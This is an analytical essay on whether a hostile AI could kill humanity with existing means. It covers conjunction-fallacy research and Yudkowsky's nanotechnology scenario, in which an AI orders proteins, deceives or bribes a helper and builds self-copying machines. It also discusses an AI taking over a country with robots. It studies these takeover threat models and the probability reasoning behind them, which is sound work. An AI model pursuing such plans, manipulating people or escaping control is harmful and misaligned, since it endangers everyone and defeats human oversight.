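# Burdensome details and the argument that AI could kill humanity with existing means

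## What the argument says and the probability behind it

People who make the existing-means argument hold that a hostile artificial intelligence could defeat or kill humanity without inventing anything first, because the weapons, machines and institutions that humans already have, or know how to make, would be enough. They contrast this with an older kind of story, in which the AI kills everyone with an exotic mechanism, one that relies on technology nobody has yet shown to work. The usual example is self-replicating molecular machines. Whether existing means would be enough depends on weapons, logistics and how societies hold together. The argument also uses a small piece of probability theory, which is easy to state and fairly easy to misapply.

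It starts from a comparison between two claims:

- An AI kills everyone with molecular machines that it invented.
- An AI kills everyone by some means.

Any future that makes the molecular-machine claim true also makes the any-means claim true. The reverse does not hold, since the AI might use a disease, a war between states, or something nobody has thought of. So the any-means claim is at least as probable as the molecular-machine claim, whatever one thinks of molecular machines. Yet a listener may well find the molecular-machine claim easier to believe, because it describes a mechanism while the any-means claim sounds vague.

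### Conjunctions and disjunctions

A conjunction is a claim that several things all happen. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B given A), the probability of B in the cases where A happens, cannot exceed 1. The same reasoning works with A and B swapped, so a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part.

How much a detail costs depends entirely on P(B given A). "An AI kills everyone, and some of the dead are Europeans" costs nothing, because the first half guarantees the second. "An AI kills everyone, and it uses molecular machines" costs a great deal if chemistry rules such machines out, and rather little if any AI able to win would have them anyway. Costs also compound. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of about 0.35. (This arithmetic is open to abuse as well: someone who cuts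 an event into many stages and guesses too low at each will get a falsely tiny product, an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.)

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things happens, and it has a floor and a ceiling:

the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B),

with the sum capped at 1. The probability sits at the floor when the less likely event only ever happens alongside the more likely one, so that it adds no new cases. It sits at the ceiling when the two never happen together. Suppose A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.8. If they are independent, the disjunction comes to 0.94 and the conjunction to 0.56. Without independence, the disjunction could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and the conjunction anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A list of routes to catastrophe therefore has no definite probability until someone says how the routes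 depend on one another.

These inequalities only rank the claims by probability, so someone who gives the any-means claim one chance in a million can accept every inequality. They also do not show that existing means are more probable than exotic ones. "An AI kills everyone with weapons that already exist" is itself a detailed claim, no more probable than the any-means claim. The conjunction rule does not rank it against the molecular-machine claim, because neither implies the other. Judging the existing-weapons claim more probable requires evidence about what the weapons can do.

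### Yudkowsky's essay and chapter

The phrase "burdensome detail" comes from *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay quotes a line from *The Mikado* about "merely corroborative detail" that lends an air of truth to an unconvincing narrative. It discusses the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone, which psychologists had found in both students and professional forecasters. Yudkowsky reasons that if people make this error, futurists can get them to believe long, detailed histories of the future, and audiences will accept a large package of unsupported claims because it includes a few strong ones. A burdensome detail is one that must be true for the claim to be true, so it lowers the claim's probability even if it makes the claim sound more plausible.

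Yudkowsky gives the example of a conversation with someone who had been impressed by a futurist's theory. According to the theory, universes replicate through black holes, and advanced civilisations make those black holes because universes have evolved to make them do so. Yudkowsky answered that it is more probable that universes replicate for any reason at all than for this particular one. The futurist had offered support for replication, but the listener had taken it as support for the whole theory.

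The essay offers several remedies, some more precise than others. It tells readers to recoil from the word "and", and to cut the probability of a two-part prediction by at least a factor of four. Yudkowsky takes that figure from the forecasting experiment, but it is a crude general rule, because the correct multiplier is P(B given A), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Readers should also consider an event happening for any reason, whereas the forecasters seem to have pictured it happening for no reason. They should add improbabilities instead of averaging them. Yudkowsky measures "absurdity" in bits, each of which halves the probability. If it is one bit absurd that President Reagan will cut support to local governments, and four bits absurd that he will support unwed mothers, the pair is five bits absurd, or 1 in 32. Someone who averages gets two and a half bits, a probability of about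 0.18, which is nearly three times the probability of the support for unwed mothers alone.

The two numbers can be added only if the second is calculated assuming the first event has happened. Suppose Reagan would support unwed mothers only in a bargain that cut money for local governments. Then, given the support, the cut is certain and adds no bits, so the total is four bits, the lowest it can be.

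Yudkowsky's plainest remedy, and the one later writers on AI could most easily use, is to take each detail of a story separately and ask, "How do we know this detail?" *Burdensome Details* ends with a sketch of a nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by a control agreement and an arms race follows. A reader applying the remedy would ask how the storyteller knows that it will be China.

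Yudkowsky (2008) covers much of the same psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in a volume on global catastrophes, but is more concerned with how money is spent. He suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than for an engineering project that would defend against such an attack from any source. The Chinese threat is more vivid, but the general defence is more useful because it isn't limited to one attacker. Measures that make humanity harder to wipe out with any technology would be better still. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against film-plot terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

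The essay's advice to readers is to discount a detailed story, while the chapter's advice to planners is to buy protection that does not depend on the details. But a defence against one specific threat can still be the better purchase if it is cheap and that threat makes up most of the risk.

The chapter also applies the rule to reassurances. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses nanotechnological war because a UN commission will develop the technology first and stop it from spreading until a defensive shield exists, the shield will defeat every outbreak, and all of this will last indefinitely. This reassurance is a conjunction, since every clause has to hold, and its detail makes people feel safer than they are. The point is fair, but some lists of safeguards are disjunctions. If any one of five safeguards would stop the disaster on its own, adding a sixth makes the reassurance stronger.

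By contrast, Yudkowsky calls human extinction in the next century a disjunctive event, because it could happen through any of the dangers in the book or through one that nobody foresaw. He concedes that this is "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". He also quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that lawyers avoid disjunctions in their closing speeches, although disjunctions are much more probable than conjunctions. That is true when both combine the same events, but a disjunction of five absurd events can be far less probable than a conjunction of five nearly certain ones.

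### What a detail does in a story

Neither text applies the rule to stories about a hostile AI. The essay never mentions AI, and the chapter's pages on conjunctions mention it only in passing, alongside space colonisation, as something that might make humanity harder to extinguish. leplen (2013), a pseudonymous doctoral student in materials science, made the connection in *For FAI*, a LessWrong post asking why people who warned about AI kept bringing up molecular nanotechnology. leplen thought nanotechnology was less likely to be achievable than human-level AI, guessed that writers included it to make the future sound more plausible, and called it a burdensome detail. leplen also thought that an AI somewhat more clever and motivated than a human leader could take control by "less magical means" such as manipulating people and rigging elections.

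Some commenters accepted this, but one had always read the original claim as saying that the AI would either invent some powerful technology or use existing technology in a new and effective way. In that commenter's view, there were a dozen ways to do that, and nanotechnology was one example. The disagreement is about whether the argument requires molecular machines or only uses them as an example, and the probability calculation depends on the answer.

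If the AI can win only by building molecular machines, then the probability of the catastrophe includes, as a factor, the probability that such machines are possible and that the AI manages to build them. The detail is then burdensome because it lowers the probability of the catastrophe itself.

Molecular machines may be just one of several ways the AI could kill humanity, with the others being to use a disease or to set states against each other. Including them as an alternative cannot lower the probability of the conclusion. It adds any cases that the other routes don't cover, and there may be many of these or none.

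The details may instead be an illustration, in which case the conclusion stays as probable as it was. A reader commenting under *Burdensome Details* objected that most detailed scenarios have this purpose. People who write them mean that something like this will happen, and many readers struggle with an abstract warning until they have a concrete case. The commenter noted that *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, yet conveys the danger of reckless experiments very well. The commenter also acknowledged the drawback that some people will mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim.

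Most details can be classified by asking what the storyteller would do if the detail turned out to be false. If the storyteller would have to withdraw the conclusion, the detail was a required step. If they would keep the conclusion but slightly lower the estimate, it was an alternative. If they would change only the example, it was an illustration.

An example that illustrates the claim can also be evidence that some way exists. If an author can give only one way an AI might kill everyone, and a chemist shows that it cannot work, the meaning of the any-means claim doesn't change, but a reader is right to think it less probable because it has lost its only support. The refutation lowers the probability much less if the author has several other examples.

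### Probable, persuasive, hard to rebut

Yudkowsky presented the conjunction fallacy again in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) found the example ridiculous and objected that "Plausible does not mean probable". The objection doesn't answer the psychologists, who had asked their subjects to rank statements by probability and, in one experiment, to bet money. But the distinction between plausible and probable is sound, and ignoring it causes a good deal of confusion about AI scenarios.

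leplen's complaint is a case in point. Much of it was about persuasion: a physicist who met the step from clever computer to nanobots too early would dismiss the whole subject, as leplen would have done. When the discussion filled up with arguments over whether molecular machines are feasible, leplen protested that the post had asked how best to present the danger. Those really are separate questions. A detail that drives chemists away may be true, and one that wins over an audience may be false. Dropping nanotechnology from the story for the sake of the chemists does not by itself make an AI catastrophe any more or less likely.

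A story can also legitimately raise a careful reader's estimate by describing a path the reader had overlooked. The reader must then revise the estimate for the any-means claim too, so that it remains at least as high as the estimate for the story.

How hard a claim is to rebut is a separate question from how probable it is. A critic can refute a detailed scenario by showing that one required step fails. The any-means claim survives every such refutation, because the critic would have to show that no means could work. This breadth makes the claim more probable than any one scenario, but it is a doubtful advantage in debate. A claim may resist rebuttal because it is true, or because it is too vague for anything to count against it. An advocate who answers each refuted route with "then some other way" commits no logical error, but if the same obstacle blocks all the refuted routes, the remaining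 routes probably face it too.

### Shared preconditions

If every route to catastrophe needs the same precondition, adding more routes cannot make up for its absence. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats models built purely from "and" or purely from "or" as simplifications, since a real disaster may depend on conditions that combine in both ways. Arguments about AI usually combine them by requiring the precondition and then any one of the routes. An obvious candidate for the precondition is the existence of an AI that would kill humanity if it could and that nobody can switch off in time.

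Scenarios that avoid exotic mechanisms can contain less obvious burdensome details. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* starts from the conjunction rule. Many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the combination even less likely, so a scenario without either is worth considering. In the paper's alternative, an AI takes over one country, builds a large robotic economy there, and then attacks everyone else. Each step is more familiar than a molecular machine, but the scenario needs all of them, so each can still lower its probability. The robotic economy would also have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and escape attack while it grew.

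According to the same post, every scenario in which the AI kills everyone and then rules the planet requires robots that can run without humans. An AI that did not mind dying with humanity would not need such robots. The preconditions that all scenarios share therefore depend on the exact conclusion, and "kills everyone" requires less than "kills everyone and survives".

An example shows how the parts fit together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the shared precondition has probability 0.1, and write

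P(catastrophe) = P(precondition) × P(at least one route works, given the precondition).

If the precondition has probability 0.1 and a single exotic route would then work with probability 0.05, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If there are instead five independent, known routes that would each work with probability 0.2, all five fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so at least one works with probability 0.67. The overall probability is then about 0.067, roughly thirteen times as high as with the exotic route.

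That result depends mostly on assuming that the five routes are independent. They may succeed or fail together, because the same defenders would stop all of them or the same missing robots would spoil all of them. In that case, five routes make the catastrophe no more likely than one would, and its probability is 0.02. Engineers meet this problem in safety systems, where a single fault can disable several backups at once. By the bounds on a disjunction, the probability that at least one route works, given the precondition, is between 0.2, the largest of the five probabilities, and 1, their sum. The probability of the catastrophe is therefore between 0.02 and 0.1.

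| Routes, given the precondition | At least one works | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One exotic route at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Five known routes at 0.2, succeeding or failing together | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Five known routes at 0.2, independent | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| The same five and the exotic route, all independent | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Ten known routes at 0.2, independent | 0.89 | 0.089 |
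| Any number of routes | at most 1 | at most 0.1 |

Adding more routes cannot raise the result above 0.1. Going from five independent routes to ten adds only about 0.02, and discussing further routes will not resolve a disagreement about the precondition.

A proof that molecular machines are impossible would reduce the probability from 0.005 to zero if they were the only way to win, but only from 0.069 to 0.067 if they were one of six routes. A critic of the six-route version would lower the probability far more by arguing that the precondition has a probability of 0.05, which would halve the total, or by finding one obstacle that blocks all the routes.

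## Experiments on how detail changes judged probability

The conjunction rule determines which of two claims is more probable, but people often judge claims without following it. The standard evidence is *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. They typically added a detail that made a claim less probable but also made it a better story.

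One of these problems resembles the task of a reader judging an AI scenario. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another judged the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Both used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

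So the forecasters gave the more detailed prediction over three times the probability of the simpler one. Yudkowsky took his factor of four from this experiment, but the ratio is only the smallest correction needed. Dividing 0.47% by 3.4 gives 0.14%, which would be right only if the two countries could not break off relations without an invasion. An analyst who thought half of all such breaks would happen without an invasion should divide by almost seven. Both calculations assume that the 0.14% was correct, though there is a case that it was too low.

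Students made the same error with a natural disaster. In a study of 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The rest estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%.

### Linda and the dice

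Each forecaster saw only one version of the prediction, but in the best-known problem people compared a short statement with a more detailed one. They read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second.

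Tversky and Kahneman describe their attempts to talk people out of this answer as "increasingly desperate". They changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, and 56% picked the feminist bank teller. They also offered two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist, and 65% of people favored the argument from resemblance.

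Training helped only when the comparison was easy to see. Doctoral students in decision science got the answer wrong about as often as undergraduates (85% versus 89%) when the two statements were in a list of eight. The error rate was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the pair on a simple scale.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by representativeness, which is how well a case fits someone's picture of a category, or how naturally an outcome follows from what they believe produces it. People find this easy to assess and probability hard, so when asked for a probability, they tend to report the fit. A separate group of 88 students ranked the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class. Their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking by probability.

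A description can fit better without being more probable, because extra detail gives it more features to match. Most people in one group thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. Most people in another group thought that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Both answers were reasonable, but in the Linda problem people answered a question about probability as if it were about fit.

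Detail does not persuade by itself. When the psychologists left out the character sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts. Detail also fails to persuade when it clashes with another detail. People thought it unlikely, for example, that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby. This may be why nanobots make the story more believable to some readers but, as leplen complained, put physicists off.

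Details in a forecast usually make it seem more probable by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., drawn at random from a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second statement was wrongly chosen by 58%. Only 29% of a new group made the same error when the heart attack belonged to Mr F. and the age to an unrelated Mr G., which removed the link between age and heart disease. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause were present, and that this high probability then raises their estimate for the two together. In a well-made scenario each step makes the next look almost inevitable, so many such probabilities can raise the reader's estimate for the whole.

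The dice problem removed both the character sketch and the word "probability". Students imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, or in 125 cases watched them. They chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in the rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of those playing for real money bet on the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it seem more typical of a mostly green die. When other students read an argument for each choice, 76% recognised the correct one, far more than in the Linda problem.

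### Disputes over what people meant

Critics replied that people had understood the questions differently from the psychologists. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case ranking the second as more likely isn't an error. Tversky and Kahneman have a good answer to this from a study in which doctors ranked the likelihood of possible symptoms in several patients, including one with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have, so they had not read the rare symptom alone as excluding the common one.

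Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that listeners expect a speaker's words to be relevant. The sketch of Linda would be irrelevant if "probable" had its mathematical sense, because people could answer the question without reading it. So they look for a sense that makes the sketch relevant, such as "plausible" or "conceivable". Eighteen students in Munich answered the Linda question, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary foreigner who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

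The students had already given an answer, so some may have chosen paraphrases that made it look sensible. A further experiment with 90 students in Salzburg avoids this problem. Some of them rated how typical Linda was of each category before ranking the probabilities. This gave the sketch a use. It also suggested that "probable" did not mean "typical", since people don't normally ask the same question twice in a row. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who were thinking aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%.

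The error also shrinks when people count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% did so, and the figure fell to 11% among students who had first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that none of 20 students made the error in the Linda problem when estimating numbers of women. They attribute much of the improvement to wording, because "how many" has hardly any meaning except the mathematical one. By their reckoning, asking for estimates rather than ranks accounts for about 30 of the 70 percentage points between the usual error rates. A reader of an AI scenario could similarly ask in how many of 1,000 imagined futures each claim comes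 true, although imagined futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

Kahneman accepted that counting helps people who see both questions, but thought the bias would return if separate groups answered them, and it did when he and Tversky tried this. Ralph Hertwig then objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" does on a party invitation. When he wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" instead, the effect disappeared.

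The two sides agreed to settle the dispute with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, or were both bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the ambiguity, while Kahneman expected the conjunction effect to persist with that wording.

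The results of the joint experiment supported Kahneman's view. Hertwig then designed a follow-up without the extra category ("high school teachers") that each group had also been estimating, and this time his wording removed the effect. In Kahneman's follow-up, people ranked and estimated several extra categories, and the effect came back. Each follow-up produced the result its designer expected. Kahneman's explanation was that having other categories to compare encourages people to judge by overall resemblance.

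In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 Americans recruited online. They left out the condition with extra categories, which had favoured Hertwig.

| Average estimate per 100 women like Linda | Bank tellers | Both, worded with "and" | Both, worded with "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
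| Mellers and colleagues, one extra category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no extra category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five extra categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no extra category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In this much larger sample, the effect appeared under both wordings, with no measurable difference between them. That counts heavily against the idea that people misread "and". But Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family, when people estimated how many men like him were Republicans or were both Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues had earlier got mixed results with James. The bias is real, but adding a fitting detail does not reliably produce it.

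### Noise, surprise and the status of the error

Researchers who accept that the conjunction fallacy occurs disagree about whether representativeness explains it. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) point to experiments by Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, who asked people about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. No one has a stereotype of such aliens, yet the fallacy was as common as with Linda-type problems. It was equally common for statements that joined facts about two different people, which don't describe a single person who could fit a stereotype.

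Costello and Watts suppose instead that people reason correctly from unreliable memories. To estimate a probability, a person samples remembered episodes and counts those in which the event happened, but misreads each one with some probability d, which is less than 0.5. If the true probability is P, the count includes a share (1 − d)P of real cases and a share d(1 − P) of mistaken ones. The average estimate is therefore

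(1 − 2d)P + d.

Suppose d is 0.1, an event has a true probability of 2%, and the same event with an added detail has a probability of 1%. The average estimates are then 11.6% and 10.8%. The detailed claim is half as likely, but the estimates are so close that random scatter will often make it seem more likely. This should happen most when the event is unlikely, the detail is likely, and the event would be likely given the detail. Experiments confirm this pattern. A good disaster scenario largely fits it, since it gives an improbable outcome a believable cause that would nearly guarantee it.

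Simple noise of this kind can reverse individual estimates, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters in Istanbul rated the detailed claim higher on average. With the same d for both claims, the detailed one should still average lower. The original model also could not produce error rates above 50%, so Costello and Watts extended it in 2016 to cover the rates of 80% and more that some problems produce. Other problems produce rates near 10%, and Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their questions to elicit errors, so the 85% figure doesn't show how often people are misled in ordinary life.

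Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, go further and defend the answers themselves. They argue that outside games of chance, people expect to learn from what happens, and judge an outcome by how much it would make them revise their beliefs. Hearing that Linda is a bank teller and still a feminist would be less surprising than hearing only that she became a bank teller, because the added detail suggests she hasn't changed. They prove that a conjunction can rank above one of its parts on a measure of this sort. For example, four heads in a row give more reason to suspect that a coin is biased than four heads followed by two tails.

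Maguire and colleagues presented Linda to some students as a record that a filter had picked out of a database, so that there was no hidden person to learn about. Of these students, 39% ranked the conjunction higher, against 64% of those given an ordinary description. In another experiment, 157 students bet repeatedly on a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet that the second roll would be red, which has a chance of 1/3, or that the first would be green and the second red, which has a chance of 2/9. On the first bet 61% chose the conjunction, and by the thirtieth 29% did. Maguire and colleagues conclude that people stopped choosing it once they had nothing left to learn about the die. But the students also saw how often they won, feedback that isn't available for predictions of human extinction, and people who had simply made a mistake would have corrected it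 in the same way.

Maguire and colleagues call their experiments "mere sketches". Even if they are right that people rank events by surprise, such a ranking doesn't show which event will happen more often. They accept that a bet on a conjunction can never pay out more often than a bet on one of its parts, but reply that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. But the conjunction rule doesn't depend on everyone having the same information. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, she is a bank teller, however much anyone learns from the news. For AI scenarios, the dispute affects whether a reader who finds the detailed version more likely is being irrational or answering a different question, but the detailed version is no more probable in either case.

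### A cause that nobody had thought of

A story can legitimately raise an estimate if it reveals an overlooked way for the event to happen. This objection is strongest against the Istanbul experiment, because no forecaster there judged both predictions. Those who read about an invasion of Poland were given a plausible cause of a diplomatic break, while the others had to think of one themselves. If the first group had then estimated the chance of a break for any reason, they might have given an even higher figure, in which case none of them would have been inconsistent.

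Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support this. In one problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The psychologists found that a motive had this effect when it was reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious, since people would think of an obvious motive unprompted. They explain a smaller effect in another forecasting problem similarly, saying that a 30% fall in American oil consumption already makes people think of a rise in oil prices, so mentioning the rise adds less.

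Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so the analysts almost certainly knew of the danger. At most the detail reminded them of it, but a reminder is still a good reason to revise an estimate that left something out.

The objection doesn't work against the direct tests. A student comparing the two statements about Linda has read about feminism before choosing, so whatever that detail taught should also inform the student's estimate for the plain statement. The same is true of the heart-attack question and the dice. In 1980, 93 people also made a direct comparison about the tennis champion Björn Borg's chances in a future Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the term "conjunction fallacy" for direct comparisons like these and call the differences between groups "conjunction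 errors".

The Istanbul result does show that the two groups' averages cannot both have been right. Perhaps 0.47% was too high because the invasion was so vivid, or perhaps 0.14% was too low because the other group had not thought hard enough about what might cause a break. A third group could have helped to decide between these explanations by reading about the invasion and then estimating the chance of a break for any reason. If they had said 0.5% or more, the detailed scenario would have helped them see how a break might happen, and the right response would have been to raise the 0.14% estimate.

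The same uncertainty applies to someone who becomes more worried after reading a story about AI. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using a scenario's plausibility as a measure of its probability.

### Lists of routes have their own bias

The existing-means argument often replaces a single detailed story with a list of routes, any one of which would be enough. This avoids the conjunction fallacy but can lead to another error, the unpacking effect: people tend to judge an event more probable once someone has listed the ways it could happen.

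The formula that Costello and Watts use shows one way it can arise. Suppose there are five routes to a disaster, no two of which can happen together, and each has a true probability of 1%. With d at 0.1 again, someone judging the disaster as a whole would on average put it at 14%. Someone judging each route separately would on average put each at 10.8%, for a total of 54%. Both figures are far above the true 5%, but the total is nearly four times the single estimate, with no new evidence, because each separate judgement adds its own noise. On this account, the remedy for that increase is to judge the disaster once instead of adding up the routes.

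In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how detail changes judged probability using fault trees, diagrams that set out the ways a system can fail. They removed branches from a tree showing why a car might not start. People should have moved all the probability of the removed causes to the branch for other problems, but they largely overlooked those causes and moved too little.

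Tversky and Derek Koehler made this the basis of support theory in 1994. The theory holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Naming particular cases that A already covers can increase its support. For example, suppose "humanity survives" has a support of 9 and "something kills everyone" has a support of 1, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If listing a plague, a war and a famine raises the support for catastrophe to 3, its judged probability rises to 25%.

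An older finding seems to point the other way. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier work, including experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel, as evidence that people overrate the chances of outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underrate equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has a 48% chance of working, because it fails if any step fails. But each step is likely to succeed, so a person who thinks through the plan judges it much safer than it is.

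These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The older result is about how people's judgements differ from the true probability, and the unpacking effect is about how judgements change after someone spells out the possibilities. A person who has given too little weight to many small risks may judge the total more accurately after seeing them listed, but may greatly overestimate it if the list is long and vivid or if they add up an inflated figure for each item. Determining which has happened requires examining the evidence for each route and how far the routes depend on one another, because the change in the estimate does not show it.

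Sceptics can exploit the same bias by listing obstacles. An AI's plan to take over the world is a series of steps, and a critic can make failure seem more probable by naming ten ways it could go wrong, just as an advocate can make success seem more probable by naming ten plans. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a defence lawyer who persuades a jury that there is reasonable doubt by telling a plausible story about another killer. A reader who has just read about five routes to catastrophe can correct some of the imbalance by working out, in as much detail, how each might fail.

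## The nanotechnology scenario and whether ordinary means can replace it

In 2013, leplen complained that people who warned about AI kept bringing up molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2008) had already described such a scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his other chapter for the volume on global catastrophes. In the scenario, an AI learns to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet, and finds someone to mix them who doesn't know what they are for. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has machines that copy themselves and rearrange matter atom by atom.

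Yudkowsky guesses that this would take about a week, and says the scenario is only what he can think of. By his count, an AI running a million times faster than a human brain would have 19,500 years of thinking time in that week and might find something better. If one path were blocked, it would choose another. It would be looking for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He proposes nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. An AI that had it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

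*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, shortens the story to a paragraph. The AI still orders proteins and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them, but the end product is now "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic self-copying machines made of diamond-like material that run on sunlight and air. They spread through the atmosphere, get into people's blood and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would do it.

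### What a lower bound commits its author to

A lower-bound scenario describes the least that a capable AI could do, not a forecast of what it would do. Yudkowsky (2006), the draft of the 2008 chapter, makes a comparison in a different argument that also fits here. An engineer can certify that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without knowing the weight at which it would collapse. The draft adds that justifying even this vaguer claim rigorously may take much of the theory needed for an exact figure.

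An author who offers a scenario as a lower bound on what an AI could do doesn't have to predict the AI's actual plan, but the AI must be capable of at least that much. People normally choose a lower bound that hardly anybody disputes. Yudkowsky thinks nanotechnology qualifies because researchers, above all the engineer Eric Drexler in his book *Nanosystems*, have analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve. A reader who doubts that analysis has no reason to accept the scenario as a lower bound, because they aren't sure any AI could carry it out.

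*AGI Ruin* states its general claim separately from its example. The claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest channel of influence over the world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Nanotechnology is the concrete example Yudkowsky usually gives. This separation makes it fairly easy to tell which details belong to the claim and which belong only to the example.

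| Element of the scenario | Status on Yudkowsky's account |
| --- | --- |
| An AI far better than people at science and engineering | Required |
| No goal that would lead it to spare people | Required |
| Some channel through which it can affect the world | Required, though the internet is only an example |
| Mail-order proteins and an unwitting helper | Illustrative |
| Self-copying machines made of diamond-like material | Illustrative |
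| The ability to do without human industry | Required |
| Speed | The AI's presumed aim in 2008, but the one-week figure is illustrative |

The diamond-like machines are an illustration, but they are also most of the evidence Yudkowsky gives for his conclusion. He writes that the lower bounds from nanotechnology "are sufficient to carry the point", and he gives no other evidence for it in that passage.

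### Attacks on the mechanism

In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal looked for the research behind "diamondoid bacteria" and found that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase. The closest real field, which studies how to build diamond-like structures atom by atom, had produced mostly computer simulations and few laboratory results, and titotal did not expect diamondoid machines any time soon.

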